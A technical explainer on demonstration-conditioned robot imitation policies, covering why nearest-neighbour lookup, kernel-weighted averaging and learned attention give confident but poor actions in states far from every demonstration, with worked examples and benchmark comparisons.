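# Why demonstration-conditioned policies fail in states far from every demonstration

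## Policies that consult demonstrations while acting

Most imitation learning systems use demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or program doing a task well, only during training. Others keep the demonstrations and compare the current situation with them at every step. When the situation resembles none of the demonstrations, the comparison still returns a result, but that result is a poor guide to what the demonstrator would have done.

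A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. For a robot arm, it might include the joint angles and the positions of the objects on the table. Real robots receive observations, such as camera images, that reveal only part of the state, but much of the literature uses the two words loosely, as does this section. An *action* is the command issued in a state, such as a small movement of the gripper. A *policy*, written π(a | s), assigns to each state s an action a, or a probability for every possible action. The *expert* is the person or program whose behaviour counts as correct, and a *demonstration* is one recording of the expert completing the task, as a sequence of states and actions.

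The simplest way to get a policy from demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, which splits the demonstrations into separate state–action pairs and chooses the policy that maximises the sum of log π(a | s) over all of them. This training ignores which states the policy's own actions will lead to.

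A *demonstration-conditioned policy*, written π(a | s, D), takes as input both the current state s and a set of demonstrations D, its *context demonstrations*, which it can consult while it acts. *AED* (Yeh, Hung et al., 2024) uses this notation for a home robot whose maker trains it in one set of environments and whose owner then shows it a few demonstrations in another. The *query state* is the state in which the policy must now act. The *match* is the demonstrated state, or weighted set of demonstrated states, that the policy selects for the query state.

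### One demonstration of a new task

*One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) gave the idea its modern form. It defines the policy as π(a | o, d), where o is the current observation and d is a single demonstration that stays fixed for the whole episode. Each training example uses two demonstrations of the same task. The network receives all of one demonstration and the observation from a single moment in the other, and is trained to output the expert's action at that moment. The two demonstrations start from different arrangements of objects, so replaying the first one's actions would not work. The network has to infer how far the task has progressed and what the demonstration implies for objects in new positions.

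Duan and colleagues tested their policy on block stacking with a seven-jointed robot arm. Each task was a target layout of two to ten blocks, such as four towers of two. The observation listed each block's position relative to the gripper. They trained on 140 layouts with 1,000 trajectories each and held back 43 layouts for testing. The policy succeeded almost every time on layouts that needed few stacking steps. On layouts that needed more, it did better with the full demonstration than with only a picture of the finished layout, although the finished layout already determines the task.

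The first demonstration-conditioned policies already relied on data from slightly off the expert's path. The group that trained them added noise to the expert's actions while recording demonstrations, so that the trajectories would cover a wider range of states, and found in preliminary experiments that behaviour cloning needed this noise to work well. With it, cloning matched DAgger, a training method in which the expert also labels states that the learner reaches by itself.

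### Three families

One-shot and few-shot imitators descend directly from that work. They train on many tasks and receive a demonstration of a new one at run time. Some also adjust their parameters to the new task before acting. The policy in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reads a complete reference demonstration throughout the episode, but on unseen tasks it first needs fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations.

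Retrieval policies look up their training data while acting. The simplest version has no trained policy. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, stored every second frame of 1,693 demonstrations from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. At run time, their system finds the stored frames nearest to the current one and blends the actions that followed them. It completed 91.7% of episodes across 40 tasks, beating three of the nine large trained models in the comparison. The trained models' actions were also closer to some training recording than the expert's own held-out actions were. Policies can therefore depend on nearby demonstrations even when they don't explicitly look them up.

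Other retrieval policies, including REGENT and those in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026), put a trained network on top of the lookup. The appeal of retrieval policies in general is that an engineer can trace an action to the recordings behind it and remove a bad recording without retraining a large model. Adang, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress this advantage in *Training-free Behavior Cloning* and identify the central difficulty as the mismatch between the robot's current situation and the recorded ones.

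The newest family consists of large sequence models that take demonstrations in their context, much as a language model takes worked examples in its prompt. ICRT, which *ICLR* (2026) describes as typical, treats control as next-token prediction. Its prompt holds a teleoperated demonstration as a stream of camera images, joint readings and actions, and the model continues the stream. RICL starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that maps images and a written instruction to robot commands. It trains that model further to use retrieved examples, so it also belongs to the retrieval family. *When Does Retrieval Help?* (Liu, Köster and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of RICL that, at each step, fetches the four demonstration frames that look most like the current image and places them before the query.

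This approach is newer in robotics than in language modeling, partly because, as *ICI-VLA* (2026) observes, the context has to carry perception, robot state, language and continuous control together. Demonstrations in a prompt do not always help. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which a language model acted directly as the policy and a single demonstration brought no overall gain.

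### How an agent ends up far from every demonstration

A *far state* is a query state that is farther from the nearest demonstrated state than training prepared the policy to handle. *Coverage* is the share of the state space close to at least one demonstrated state. Experts are good at their tasks, so their recordings tend to cover a narrow region of that space.

The agent can leave the corridor with no outside help. A learned policy is never exactly right. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action is likely to be worse, and so on. This is *compounding error*, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on it. Suppose that a policy π errs with probability ε per step on the states that the expert visits, that the task lasts T steps, and that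 each step costs between 0 and 1. Writing J for total cost and π* for the expert,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The T² in the bound T²ε comes from multiplying two quantities. The chance of ever leaving the expert's path over T steps is at most Tε. Once off the path, the policy may incur the full cost at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. In a 100-step task, a policy that errs once in a thousand steps would make an average of 0.1 mistakes per episode if mistakes stayed isolated, but the bound allows an extra cost of 10.

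This growth occurs in an example by Kääriäinen, cited by Ross and colleagues. A predictor learns to guess the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but must then predict from its own previous guess. With the same two numbers, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

Quadratic growth is a worst case, and how fast the extra cost grows depends on how hard mistakes are to undo. Ross and colleagues show that if the expert could repair any single mistake at a cost of at most u, the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only linearly with the task length T. In this bound, however, ε is the learner's error on the states it visits itself. Clean demonstrations contain few of those states, so low error on the demonstrations does not establish that ε is low.

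The same bounds apply when the policy can consult demonstrations, because once D is fixed for an episode, π(a | s, D) is a function of the state like any other policy. Conditioning on D can still lower ε or make recovery easier.

The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions, since a motor command is almost always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors in execution can exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. Lazzati and colleagues construct a case in which the loss grows as 2^T·ε, but they find that it grows only on the order of T²ε when each action simply sets the next position, as many robot controllers roughly do. These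 are worst-case results. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that compounding stays limited when the expert's data are spread out enough, which fits Duan's experience with noise.

Measurements on ordinary manipulation tasks fall in between. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected small action errors at many states across twelve tasks to see whether they grew. The errors clearly shrank at only a few states. Growth was common where the rate could be determined, and letting the policy replan after the error seldom turned growth into shrinkage. But most of the growth came early, so a short measurement overstates how much the error will eventually grow.

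Lazzati and colleagues found a related effect in success rates. On 90 LIBERO tasks, policies that chose one action at a time from the current image succeeded 68.9% of the time. Policies that acted at each step on an older image reached 94.0%. The older image predates some of the drift, so it looks more like the training data. (Part of the gain has another source: human demonstrators pause and hesitate, and a policy that receives only the present image cannot reproduce that.)

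Drift also shows up in what a demonstration-conditioned policy retrieves. Liu and colleagues tested RICL's lookup on states from the same test scenes and found that 87.2% of the retrieved frames came from the right task when the states were on expert trajectories, compared with 51.8% when the policy itself had reached them. The measure is crude, because a frame from a related task can still be useful and the policy failed in most of these episodes, but the fall is large.

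Outside events can put a policy in a state far from every demonstration in a single step. *Deep Demonstration Tracing* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the demonstration transformer, gives two examples. In one, a robot arm lifts a block as shown, but the block slips from the gripper. The demonstration contains no dropped block, and a conventional one-shot imitator fails to pick it up again. In the other, a car follows a demonstrated route through a car park and meets a truck that was not there during the recording, so its surroundings differ from the demonstration even though its position matches perfectly. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier one-shot studies mostly assumed nearly identical conditions at recording and at run time, in which case a policy would need to do little more than find the corresponding state and replay the expert's actions.

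An episode may also begin in an unusual state. Compounding-error bounds don't cover this case, because they assume that the learner and the expert start from the same distribution of states. Benchmarks can hide the problem by using a fixed set of starting states, as the standard LIBERO test does. Grachev and colleagues cite recent studies in which policies did much worse after changes to the robot's starting position, the camera angle or the layout of objects.

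### Far from the context, or far from the training data

A query state can be far from the context demonstrations even when the state and its task are close to what the policy met in training. In Duan's block stacking, for example, a demonstration may show a block being picked up at the left edge of the table while the real block lies at the right. No demonstrated state is near in raw coordinates, but training contained thousands of pick-ups from all over the table. The policy therefore has a general skill of reaching for blocks and needs the demonstration only to learn which block comes next.

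Learned one-shot imitators can generalise because they are trained on large amounts of action-labelled data, but the coverage of those data still limits how far they generalise, as *POIL* (2026) points out.

An experiment with RICL roughly separates the two influences. In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran one frozen model on 12 tasks that were in its retrieval training and 8 that were not. For each task, they supplied either 20 demonstrations of that task or 20 of a different one.

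| Success rate | Tasks in retrieval training | Held-out tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations of the same task | 87.9% | 26.2% |
| Demonstrations of another task | 1.7% | 0.6% |

In the upper row, the context is equally relevant in both columns, yet the success rate falls by more than 60 points on tasks from outside the training set. Some of that gap may reflect harder tasks, since the two sets differ and the policy never succeeded on five of the eight held-out tasks. The lower row shows that having trained on a task does not make up for wrong context in this policy. However, a wrong demonstration is a harsher test than a distant one because it clearly shows a different goal. When Liu and colleagues gave their own version of RICL frames drawn at random from a buffer of many tasks, the policy still succeeded in 26.0% of episodes, compared with 40.0% with the usual image lookup. Irrelevant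 context seems to do less damage when it does not point to one coherent alternative goal.

The failure is worst when the current state is far from both the demonstration the policy consults and its training data, as when a policy is shown a new task once and then something happens that neither contains. A one-shot imitator with broad training may seldom reach such a state. A retrieval policy built on a single task is in one whenever it is far from its demonstrations, because those demonstrations are also its training data. A pretrained image encoder can help it compare states but adds no knowledge of actions, so the policy has no other experience of the task to draw on.

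## Matching by distance when nothing is near

The simplest retrieval policies use a fixed formula rather than a trained network to turn the retrieved demonstrations into an action. Of the two common formulas, one copies the action from the nearest demonstrated state, and the other averages the actions from several of the nearest. Both return an action for every query state, however far it is from the demonstrations.

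### Copying the nearest action

Write the demonstrated states as s₁, …, s_N and the expert's actions in them as a₁, …, a_N. For a query state s, the one-nearest-neighbour rule is

π(s, D) = a_j, where j is the index that minimises the distance d(s, s_i).

*REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) calls this rule Retrieve and Play. The rule needs no training, only a choice of distance. For robot states, which are lists of numbers such as positions, it used Euclidean distance. For Atari games, a standard image network turned the latest four frames into an *embedding*, a list of 512 numbers, and the rule compared embeddings. For ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, it compared images by structural similarity.

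Some state in a finite set of demonstrations is always nearest to the current state. The rule uses distance only to select that state, s_j, and outputs a_j whether s_j is a millimetre away or a metre.

Some trained networks behave similarly. A diffusion policy generates action sequences by removing noise step by step. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 30 demonstrations of a robot grasping a cup. When the researchers replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the network still produced a close copy of one of the 30 recorded action sequences.

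They also built an explicit lookup table that keeps the similarity score of the best match and does not act if that score is below a threshold. The threshold is hard to set. At 0.9, the table rejected all seven altered scenes in their test. At 0.75, it accepted five of those scenes and matched each to the right recording.

### Averaging several neighbours

If a policy copies a single neighbour, its action jumps whenever a different state becomes the nearest. A kernel-weighted average is smoother:

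π(s, D) = Σ w_i a_i, with w_i = K(d_i) / Σ_j K(d_j).

Here d_i is the distance from s to s_i, the sums run over the k nearest demonstrated states, and the *kernel* K is a function that shrinks as distance grows. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation* (Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues, 2021) uses K = exp(−d) in its image-based policy, VINN. Grachev and colleagues use exp(−d/τ), where a smaller τ concentrates the weight on the closest states. Another common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/h²), whose *bandwidth* h sets how quickly a demonstrated state's weight falls with distance. Pari and colleagues point out that using too few neighbours makes the actions jerky, while using too many lets in unrelated examples.

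Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one. Without that step, the action would shrink towards zero as the agent moved away from the data. But the division can also remove information about how far away the agent is. If every d_i grows by the same amount c, each exp(−d_i) is multiplied by exp(−c), which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The weights therefore depend only on the differences between the distances, or between the squared distances in the Gaussian case.

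### A straight path and a query ten units away

In a small example, a demonstration visits (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) and (4,0). The expert moves one unit right in the first four states and stops in the last. The table gives the weights for queries at (2,0), on the path; (2,10), ten units above the path; and (14,0), ten units beyond its end.

| Demonstrated state | Action | exp(−d²) at (2,0) | exp(−d²) at (2,10) | exp(−d) at (2,10) | exp(−d²) at (14,0) |
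| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | right | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| (1,0) | right | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| (2,0) | right | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| (3,0) | right | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| (4,0) | stop | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

From (2,0), the squared distances are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. From (2,10), they are 104, 101, 100, 101 and 104. The extra 100 multiplies every Gaussian term by e⁻¹⁰⁰, and this factor cancels when each term is divided by the sum, so the two columns are identical. Before the division, the terms add up to 1.77 at (2,0) and to about 6.6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at (2,10). The division removes this difference, which is the evidence that nothing is near (2,10).

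At (2,10) the agent therefore moves 0.99 units right and not down at all. It passes x = 4 after three steps and slows almost to a stop, still at height 10. With Retrieve and Play, the agent moves right twice and stops at (4,10), so in both cases it repeats the demonstrated movement in the wrong place.

With exp(−d), the weights at (2,10) are nearly equal. Higher up, they approach 0.2 each, and the action approaches the demonstration's average action, which is 0.8 units right. The agent then no longer responds to how far along the path it is.

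At (14,0), the Gaussian gives the last state a weight within one part in a billion of 1. The agent stands still ten units past the goal, and its weights look like those of a perfect match. The kernel exp(−d) does worse. Everywhere beyond the end of the path, it gives the last state a weight of 0.64, so the agent moves 0.36 units right at every step and never stops. A wider Gaussian doesn't help either, because with exp(−d²/100) the agent at (14,0) moves 0.70 units right.

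No kernel can fix this, because a weighted average always lies between the actions being averaged. The demonstration contains only "right" and "stop", and no average of them points down or left, the directions that lead back.

Sometimes a copied action leads back to the path. An agent at (−10,0), for example, copies "right" and returns. Similarly, when Pari and colleagues had a robot open cabinet doors, the copied movements tended to re-centre it after a mistake. Whether copying helps depends on the direction of the actions at the edge of the data.

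### When the neighbours disagree

The average of two good actions can be a bad one. Suppose half of the demonstrations steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1). An agent midway between the two groups weights them equally, gets an average of 0 and drives into the obstacle. VINN relies on the average of valid actions being valid. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists averaging distinct strategies as a source of error separate from drift into unfamiliar states.

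The two errors can combine. With one left-steering state at (−1,0) and one right-steering state at (1,0), an agent standing on the left-steering state gives it a weight of 0.88 under exp(−d), for a net steering of −0.76. Ten units further back, at (−1,−10), the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so left and right almost cancel and the net steering is only −0.10. The Gaussian kernel gives 0.98 and 0.02 in both places. It preserves the choice to steer left, but for the same reason that it ignored the ten units in the straight-path example.

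Copying one neighbour avoids averaging left and right actions, but the agent may switch back and forth between them if the nearest demonstration keeps changing. Averaging often works better in practice. Grachev and colleagues' lookup succeeded in 78.6% of LIBERO episodes with a single neighbour and in 89.4% to 92.7% with between 4 and 32. Their full system also reduces the weight of neighbours whose actions differ from the dominant group, but removing that step changed the success rate by at most one percentage point. LIBERO may contain few states where the demonstrated actions conflict, so this result doesn't show that conflicts are harmless elsewhere.

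### Distance in many dimensions and in images

The examples so far have two dimensions, but a robot's state can have dozens and an image embedding hundreds. When many coordinates vary independently, the distances between points become nearly equal. For two random points from a standard normal distribution in n dimensions, the squared distance averages 2n, and its standard deviation is √(2/n) times that average. In 2 dimensions the standard deviation is as large as the average. In 512 dimensions it is about 6% of the average, so the nearest point is barely nearer than the others and small, irrelevant changes can alter the ranking. The effect is weaker in real recordings because their coordinates change together as the task progresses.

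The scale of the distances causes another problem, because kernel weights depend on absolute differences. In the 512-dimensional case, squared distances typically differ by about 64. The kernel exp(−d²) turns that gap into a factor of more than 10²⁷, so the average puts nearly all its weight on the nearest neighbour. Grachev and colleagues avoid this by dividing each part of their distance (images, robot pose, language and so on) by its median within a task before adding the parts.

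Even a well-scaled distance can measure the wrong thing. A shadow may change thousands of pixels, while a gripper missing a handle may change only a few. When Grachev et al. compared raw pixels instead of embeddings, the success rate fell from 91.7% to 57.2%. In a separate study, He et al. also matched raw pixels. On the demonstrated cup positions, the lookup always returned the right recording, yet the robot completed only 63.3% of its attempts.

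Embeddings differ widely in quality. With a general-purpose image network, Pari and colleagues' robot opened no doors in 30 attempts. After they trained the network further on the door recordings, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts. It still depended on visible landmarks, and failed in all ten attempts when they covered the signs, the handle and both nearby bins.

Grachev and colleagues propose a way to check an embedding without running the robot. Their *local action consistency* is

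LAC = 1 − (mean squared action difference to the 8 nearest frames) / (mean squared action difference to all frames of the same task).

A value of 1 means near frames have identical actions, and 0 means their actions are no more alike than those of arbitrary frames from the same task. The measure correlated with the lookup's success across embeddings (r = 0.78), but it couldn't reliably rank embeddings of similar quality.

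It did expose a failure in embeddings from π₀, a large robot model, which supported 86.9% success before fine-tuning on LIBERO and 17.9% afterwards. The fine-tuned embeddings had collapsed into one cluster per task, so the nearest frame came from the right task but often from the wrong moment. However, LAC uses held-out demonstration frames as its queries, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the embeddings work in states far from all demonstrations.

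A good embedding can also place an unfamiliar scene close to recorded ones. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, layout, robot starting position and other features, Grachev and colleagues' lookup still succeeded in 82.4% of episodes. Its success rate fell by 9.3 points, less than that of any of the nine trained models they tested. Recorded actions can therefore still work when an image is unlike every recording. But in the straight-path example, the agent itself is in the wrong place, and a better embedding would not supply the missing action.

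### The nearest distance as a noisy density estimate

In *Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning*, Xie, Chand and colleagues (2025) give a statistical reason to distrust the single nearest neighbour. They study how to choose extra training data from a large archive of recordings when a new task has only a few demonstrations. Earlier methods kept an archived sample if its squared distance to the nearest sample from the new demonstrations was below a threshold.

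Their argument starts from a *kernel density estimate*, which places a small Gaussian bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. The total at any location estimates how common the data are there. Up to a constant, it equals Σ exp(−d_i²/h²). As the bandwidth h shrinks to zero, the nearest bump dominates the sum, and

−h² log Σ exp(−d_i²/h²) → min d_i².

Ranking samples by their distance to the nearest recording is equivalent to ranking them by a kernel density estimate as the kernel width approaches zero. This estimate is noisy because each sample's score depends on only one recording. A sample close to a single stray recording can outrank one slightly farther from a dozen good ones.

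Xie and colleagues' experiments partly support this argument. On five LIBERO tasks, training on data chosen by smallest distance gave an average success rate of 64.2%. Choosing by a smoothed density, which also accounted for correlations between the embedding's coordinates, raised it to 69.6%, and also correcting for how common each kind of sample was in the archive raised it to 70.0%. In a task where half of the archive showed a nut going onto the wrong peg, smoothing alone lowered success from 69% to 61%, and the correction raised it to 84%. The smoothed method also performed poorly with embeddings from BYOL, the self-supervised technique that Pari and colleagues used.

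The same argument applies to selecting actions as to selecting data. As h shrinks, the kernel-weighted average turns into Retrieve and Play, where one bad recording can determine the action. This is consistent with the LIBERO results above, where using a single neighbour did worse than using several. The sum in the denominator of the Gaussian average is the density estimate, up to a constant, and normalisation discards it. A policy could use the ratio to choose an action and keep the denominator as a warning when few demonstrations are nearby.

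Smoothing reduces noise when several neighbours are relevant. In a far state, all the neighbours may be irrelevant in the same way, so averaging more of them doesn't remove the error they share.

### The mixed record of Retrieve and Play

Retrieve and Play did well for such a simple rule when Sridhar and colleagues tested it in environments that the competing generalist models had not been trained on. They scaled the scores so that 0 matched random play and 1 matched the expert. Across three Atari games and five Metaworld tasks, in which a simulated arm handles doors, boxes and other objects, the rule averaged 0.47. JAT, a network trained on many games and robot tasks, averaged 0.02, and its best variant reached 0.17. With four demonstrations per game, Retrieve and Play also beat the published scores of MTT, a transformer that takes whole demonstrations as input, on three of four unseen ProcGen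 games.

Scores varied widely around the average. With the largest demonstration sets, the rule scored 0.82 on Ms. Pac-Man and 0.81 on closing a box, but 0.33 on picking an object from a bin, 0.18 on Pong and 0.05 on Alien.

Pfeifer and colleagues tested the same rule on simulated legged robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the aim is to move forward. It did badly:

| Average score | Hopper | Ant | Walker | HalfCheetah |
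| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieve and Play | 712 | −306 | 419 | −179 |
| Kernel-weighted average | 1,704 | 847 | 1,485 | 1,946 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,314 | 2,376 | 2,658 | 1,063 |

The two papers' findings conflict less than these results suggest, because both groups found Retrieve and Play weak on Hopper, a one-legged robot. In Sridhar and colleagues' tests, it got only 0.21 to 0.26 of the way from random to expert performance. In Pfeifer and colleagues' comparison, it scored 712 points, a fifth of the best policy's 3,546.

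Retrieve and Play owes part of its good reputation to comparison with a weak baseline. Sridhar and colleagues trained their behaviour-cloning baseline for only three passes over the demonstrations, and it scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on Hopper, well below Retrieve and Play. On the same task, Pfeifer and colleagues' behaviour cloning scored more than three times as high as Retrieve and Play.

The tasks also differ in how easily a policy can recover from an error. A Metaworld action moves the gripper a short way, and after a slightly wrong move the arm can usually still reach the object. Hopper must balance on one leg, and a slightly wrong torque can make it fall, which ends the episode. This matches the theoretical result that errors do more harm when they are hard to undo. The number of state dimensions is a poor explanation for the difference, because a Hopper state has only 11 numbers and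 a Metaworld state has 39. Continuous actions can't be the whole explanation either, since Metaworld has them too.

Precision probably matters more. If the expert's action changes by up to L for each unit of distance between states, an action copied from a state δ away can be wrong by up to Lδ. Averaging neighbours on different sides of the query cancels some of this error. In Pfeifer and colleagues' results, averaging more than doubled the Hopper score and beat behaviour cloning on HalfCheetah, so much of Retrieve and Play's weakness on these robots seems to come from relying on one neighbour.

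More data helps on some tasks more than others. Going from 25 to 100 demonstrations raised the rule's score from 0.58 to 0.81 on closing a box, but only from 0.21 to 0.25 on Hopper.

Sridhar and colleagues also derive a bound that links coverage to performance. It applies to REGENT, their trained policy, which gives the copied action a weight of e^(−λd) and a neural network the rest. Let d* be the distance from the most isolated possible state to its nearest demonstrated state. For discrete actions and an episode of H steps, the loss relative to the expert is at most

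min{H, H²(1 − e^(−λd*))}.

The proof bounds how much two policies of REGENT's form can differ, so it applies to the expert only if the expert's behaviour also has that form. In particular, the expert must usually choose the copied action when a demonstrated state is close.

Even then, the bound is rarely informative. Sridhar and colleagues scale distances so that 1 is the 95th percentile of nearest-neighbour distances within the demonstrations, and they cap larger distances at 1. With their λ = 10 and a 100-step episode, the bound improves on the trivial limit H only if d* is below about 0.001. For d* to be that small, the demonstrations would have to fill the state space almost completely, so no state would be far from all of them.

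## Learned attention over demonstrated states

A kernel-weighted average uses a distance chosen in advance, whereas *attention* learns how to compare states. A network turns the current state and every demonstrated state into vectors, and training adjusts the network until comparing those vectors leads to good actions. The comparison can then ignore a shadow but respond to a gripper that misses a handle, if the correct actions in the training data depended on the gripper's position and not on the shadow. Training has not fitted the comparison to states unlike the training data.

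### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer uses three kinds of vector. The *query* q comes from the current state. Each demonstrated state supplies a *key* k_i, which the layer compares with the query, and a *value* v_i, which carries the information to pass on, such as what the expert did there. The weight on demonstrated state i is

w_i = exp(q·k_i/√d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j/√d),

and the layer outputs the weighted sum Σ w_i v_i. Papers usually shorten the formula for the weights to softmax(qk/√d). Here q·k is the *dot product*, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, and d is the number of coordinates. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, dot products have a standard deviation of √d, so dividing by √d keeps the scores in a similar range for short and long lists of coordinates.

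These weights are closely related to the Gaussian kernel. Because q·k = (|q|² + |k|² − |q − k|²)/2, each exponential splits into three factors:

exp(q·k/√d) = exp(|q|²/2√d) · exp(|k|²/2√d) · exp(−|q − k|²/2√d).

The first factor is the same for every demonstrated state, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. If all keys have the same length, the second factor cancels too, leaving a Gaussian kernel on learned vectors. Attention therefore has the same weakness as the kernel, because its weights add up to one however far the query is from every key.

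*One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (2024) proves that gradient descent can teach a single attention layer the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the nearest example, and that the trained layer is robust to a shift in the test inputs. This robustness is limited for a policy, because the policy would still copy the nearest demonstrated action, which kept the agent ten units from the path in the straight-line example.

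### The demonstration transformer

Chen and colleagues modelled the demonstration transformer on how a driver might deal with the unexpected truck in their car-park example, with a stage for each of the driver's steps. The driver picks out the part of the route that matters now, notes what the expert did there, then steers round the truck and rejoins the route further on.

In the first stage, the same encoder turns the current state into a query and each expert state into a key, so identical states get identical vectors. The softmax formula then gives a weight to every expert state. In the second stage, another encoder turns each expert state and its action into a value, and the layer takes the weighted sum of these values. The result summarises what the expert did in the selected states. The third stage combines this summary with the vector for the current state, either by adding them or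 by joining them and applying a nonlinear layer. The policy network stacks six of these attention layers, each taking its query from the output of the one before, and a small network at the end outputs the action.

The third stage matters most in a far state. The summary from the second stage always lies between the values, just as a kernel average lies between the demonstrated actions. The third stage combines this summary with the current state, and the resulting action is not limited to that range, so the agent could move down towards the path even if the expert never did. Whether it does depends on training, which Chen and colleagues did by trial and error in simulation.

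Chen and colleagues tested the stages by removing parts of the network's input or structure. The policy succeeded 94% of the time when the second stage had all of the expert's state–action pairs, 73% with a random 40% of them, and 28% with 10%. Cutting the number of fusion steps from six to three lowered success from 94% to 30%, and using a single step lowered it to 2%. They don't state whether they retrained the network for each setting. If they did not, the fusion-step result is weak evidence for the design, because removing layers from a trained network usually breaks it.

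A more informative ablation replaced the whole architecture with a standard transformer. On mazes outside the training set, the transformer levelled off at a clearly lower success rate, which suggests that the three-stage structure helps a policy use a new demonstration. But these mazes contained no unforeseen obstacles, so it remains unclear whether the structure also helps in states far from the demonstration.

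### One task vector, or a new summary at every step

Many earlier policies compress the demonstrations into one vector z and choose actions with π(a | s, z). The vector identifies the task and stays the same throughout the episode. TaskEmb, a method by James, Bloesch and Davison, builds it from only the first and last frames of each demonstration. When acting, the policy can't use anything that z leaves out, such as the order of the steps in between.

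A fixed vector z has one advantage in far states: it does not depend on the current state, so drifting off course cannot corrupt it. In an attention policy, an unfamiliar state can cause errors both as a direct input to the action and through the query that selects the matching demonstrated state.

SCAN, which Yeh, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Stage Conscious Attention Network (SCAN)*, designed for tasks with several stages, recomputes its summary for every frame of the robot's episode. For demonstration i, it calculates

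A_i = softmax(E W H_iᵀ) and C_i = A_i H_i.

The rows of E describe the frames the robot has seen so far, the rows of H_i describe the frames of the demonstration, and W is a learned matrix. Each row of A_i holds one robot frame's weights over the demonstration and sums to 1. SCAN then averages the summaries C_i over all demonstrations.

SCAN finds the relevant stage in each demonstration before averaging across them, which helps when demonstrations run at different speeds. If one demonstrator grasps a cube at frame 20 and another at frame 40, averaging the recordings frame by frame mixes grasping with placing. In the published attention maps, the weights concentrate near the start of the stage the robot is carrying out, although the training data had no stage labels.

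Yeh and colleagues tested SCAN on a simulated arm in 56 environments with unseen objects, with 20 attempts in each. The table gives success rates without fine-tuning, using five demonstrations recorded on a different model of arm.

| Method | Pick and place | Pick, place and push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCAN | 65.3% | 32.4% |
| Frame-by-frame averaging, then attention | 48.0% | 25.5% |
| First and last frames only (TaskEmb) | 18.7% | 12.2% |

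When the demonstrations came from the same model of arm, SCAN kept its lead on the two-stage task but scored slightly lower than frame-by-frame averaging on the three-stage task (47.9% against 48.1%).

SCAN's weights add up to 1 within each demonstration, so a demonstration in which no frame resembles the current one counts as much in the average as one with a perfect match.

### Why a far state can get a confident match

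In a far state, the query is already an extrapolation before it is compared with the demonstrated states, because the encoder was trained on a limited range of states. For example, if the encoder is a plain network of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, its output is piecewise linear. Far enough along any straight line away from the data, the output moves in one fixed direction and keeps getting longer, unless it stops changing altogether. The trained parameters determine that direction, with no expert data to check it against.

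The dot product of a query and a key equals |q||k|cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. Lengthening the query multiplies all its scores by the same number, which sharpens attention by widening the gaps between scores without changing their ranking. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the query's length as an inverse temperature. If the keys have equal lengths, the query's direction alone determines which one gets the most weight.

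The next table uses the keys (1,0) and (0,1) and leaves out the division by √d.

| Query | Distance to nearest key | Weights | Weights after scaling the query to length 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.61, 0.39 |
| (10, 5) | 10.3 | 0.993, 0.007 | 0.61, 0.39 |
| (−10, −5) | 11.7 | 0.007, 0.993 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| (7, 7) | 9.2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

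The query (1,0) matches the first key exactly and gives it a weight of 0.73. The query (10,5) is more than ten units from both keys but gives the first one a weight of 0.993. The query (−10,−5) points away from both keys, but the second gets nearly all the weight because its score of −5 is higher than the first key's −10. A high attention weight therefore doesn't show that the query is close to a demonstrated state. Evenly spread weights don't reliably show that it is far away either, since they can also mean that several demonstrated states match equally well.

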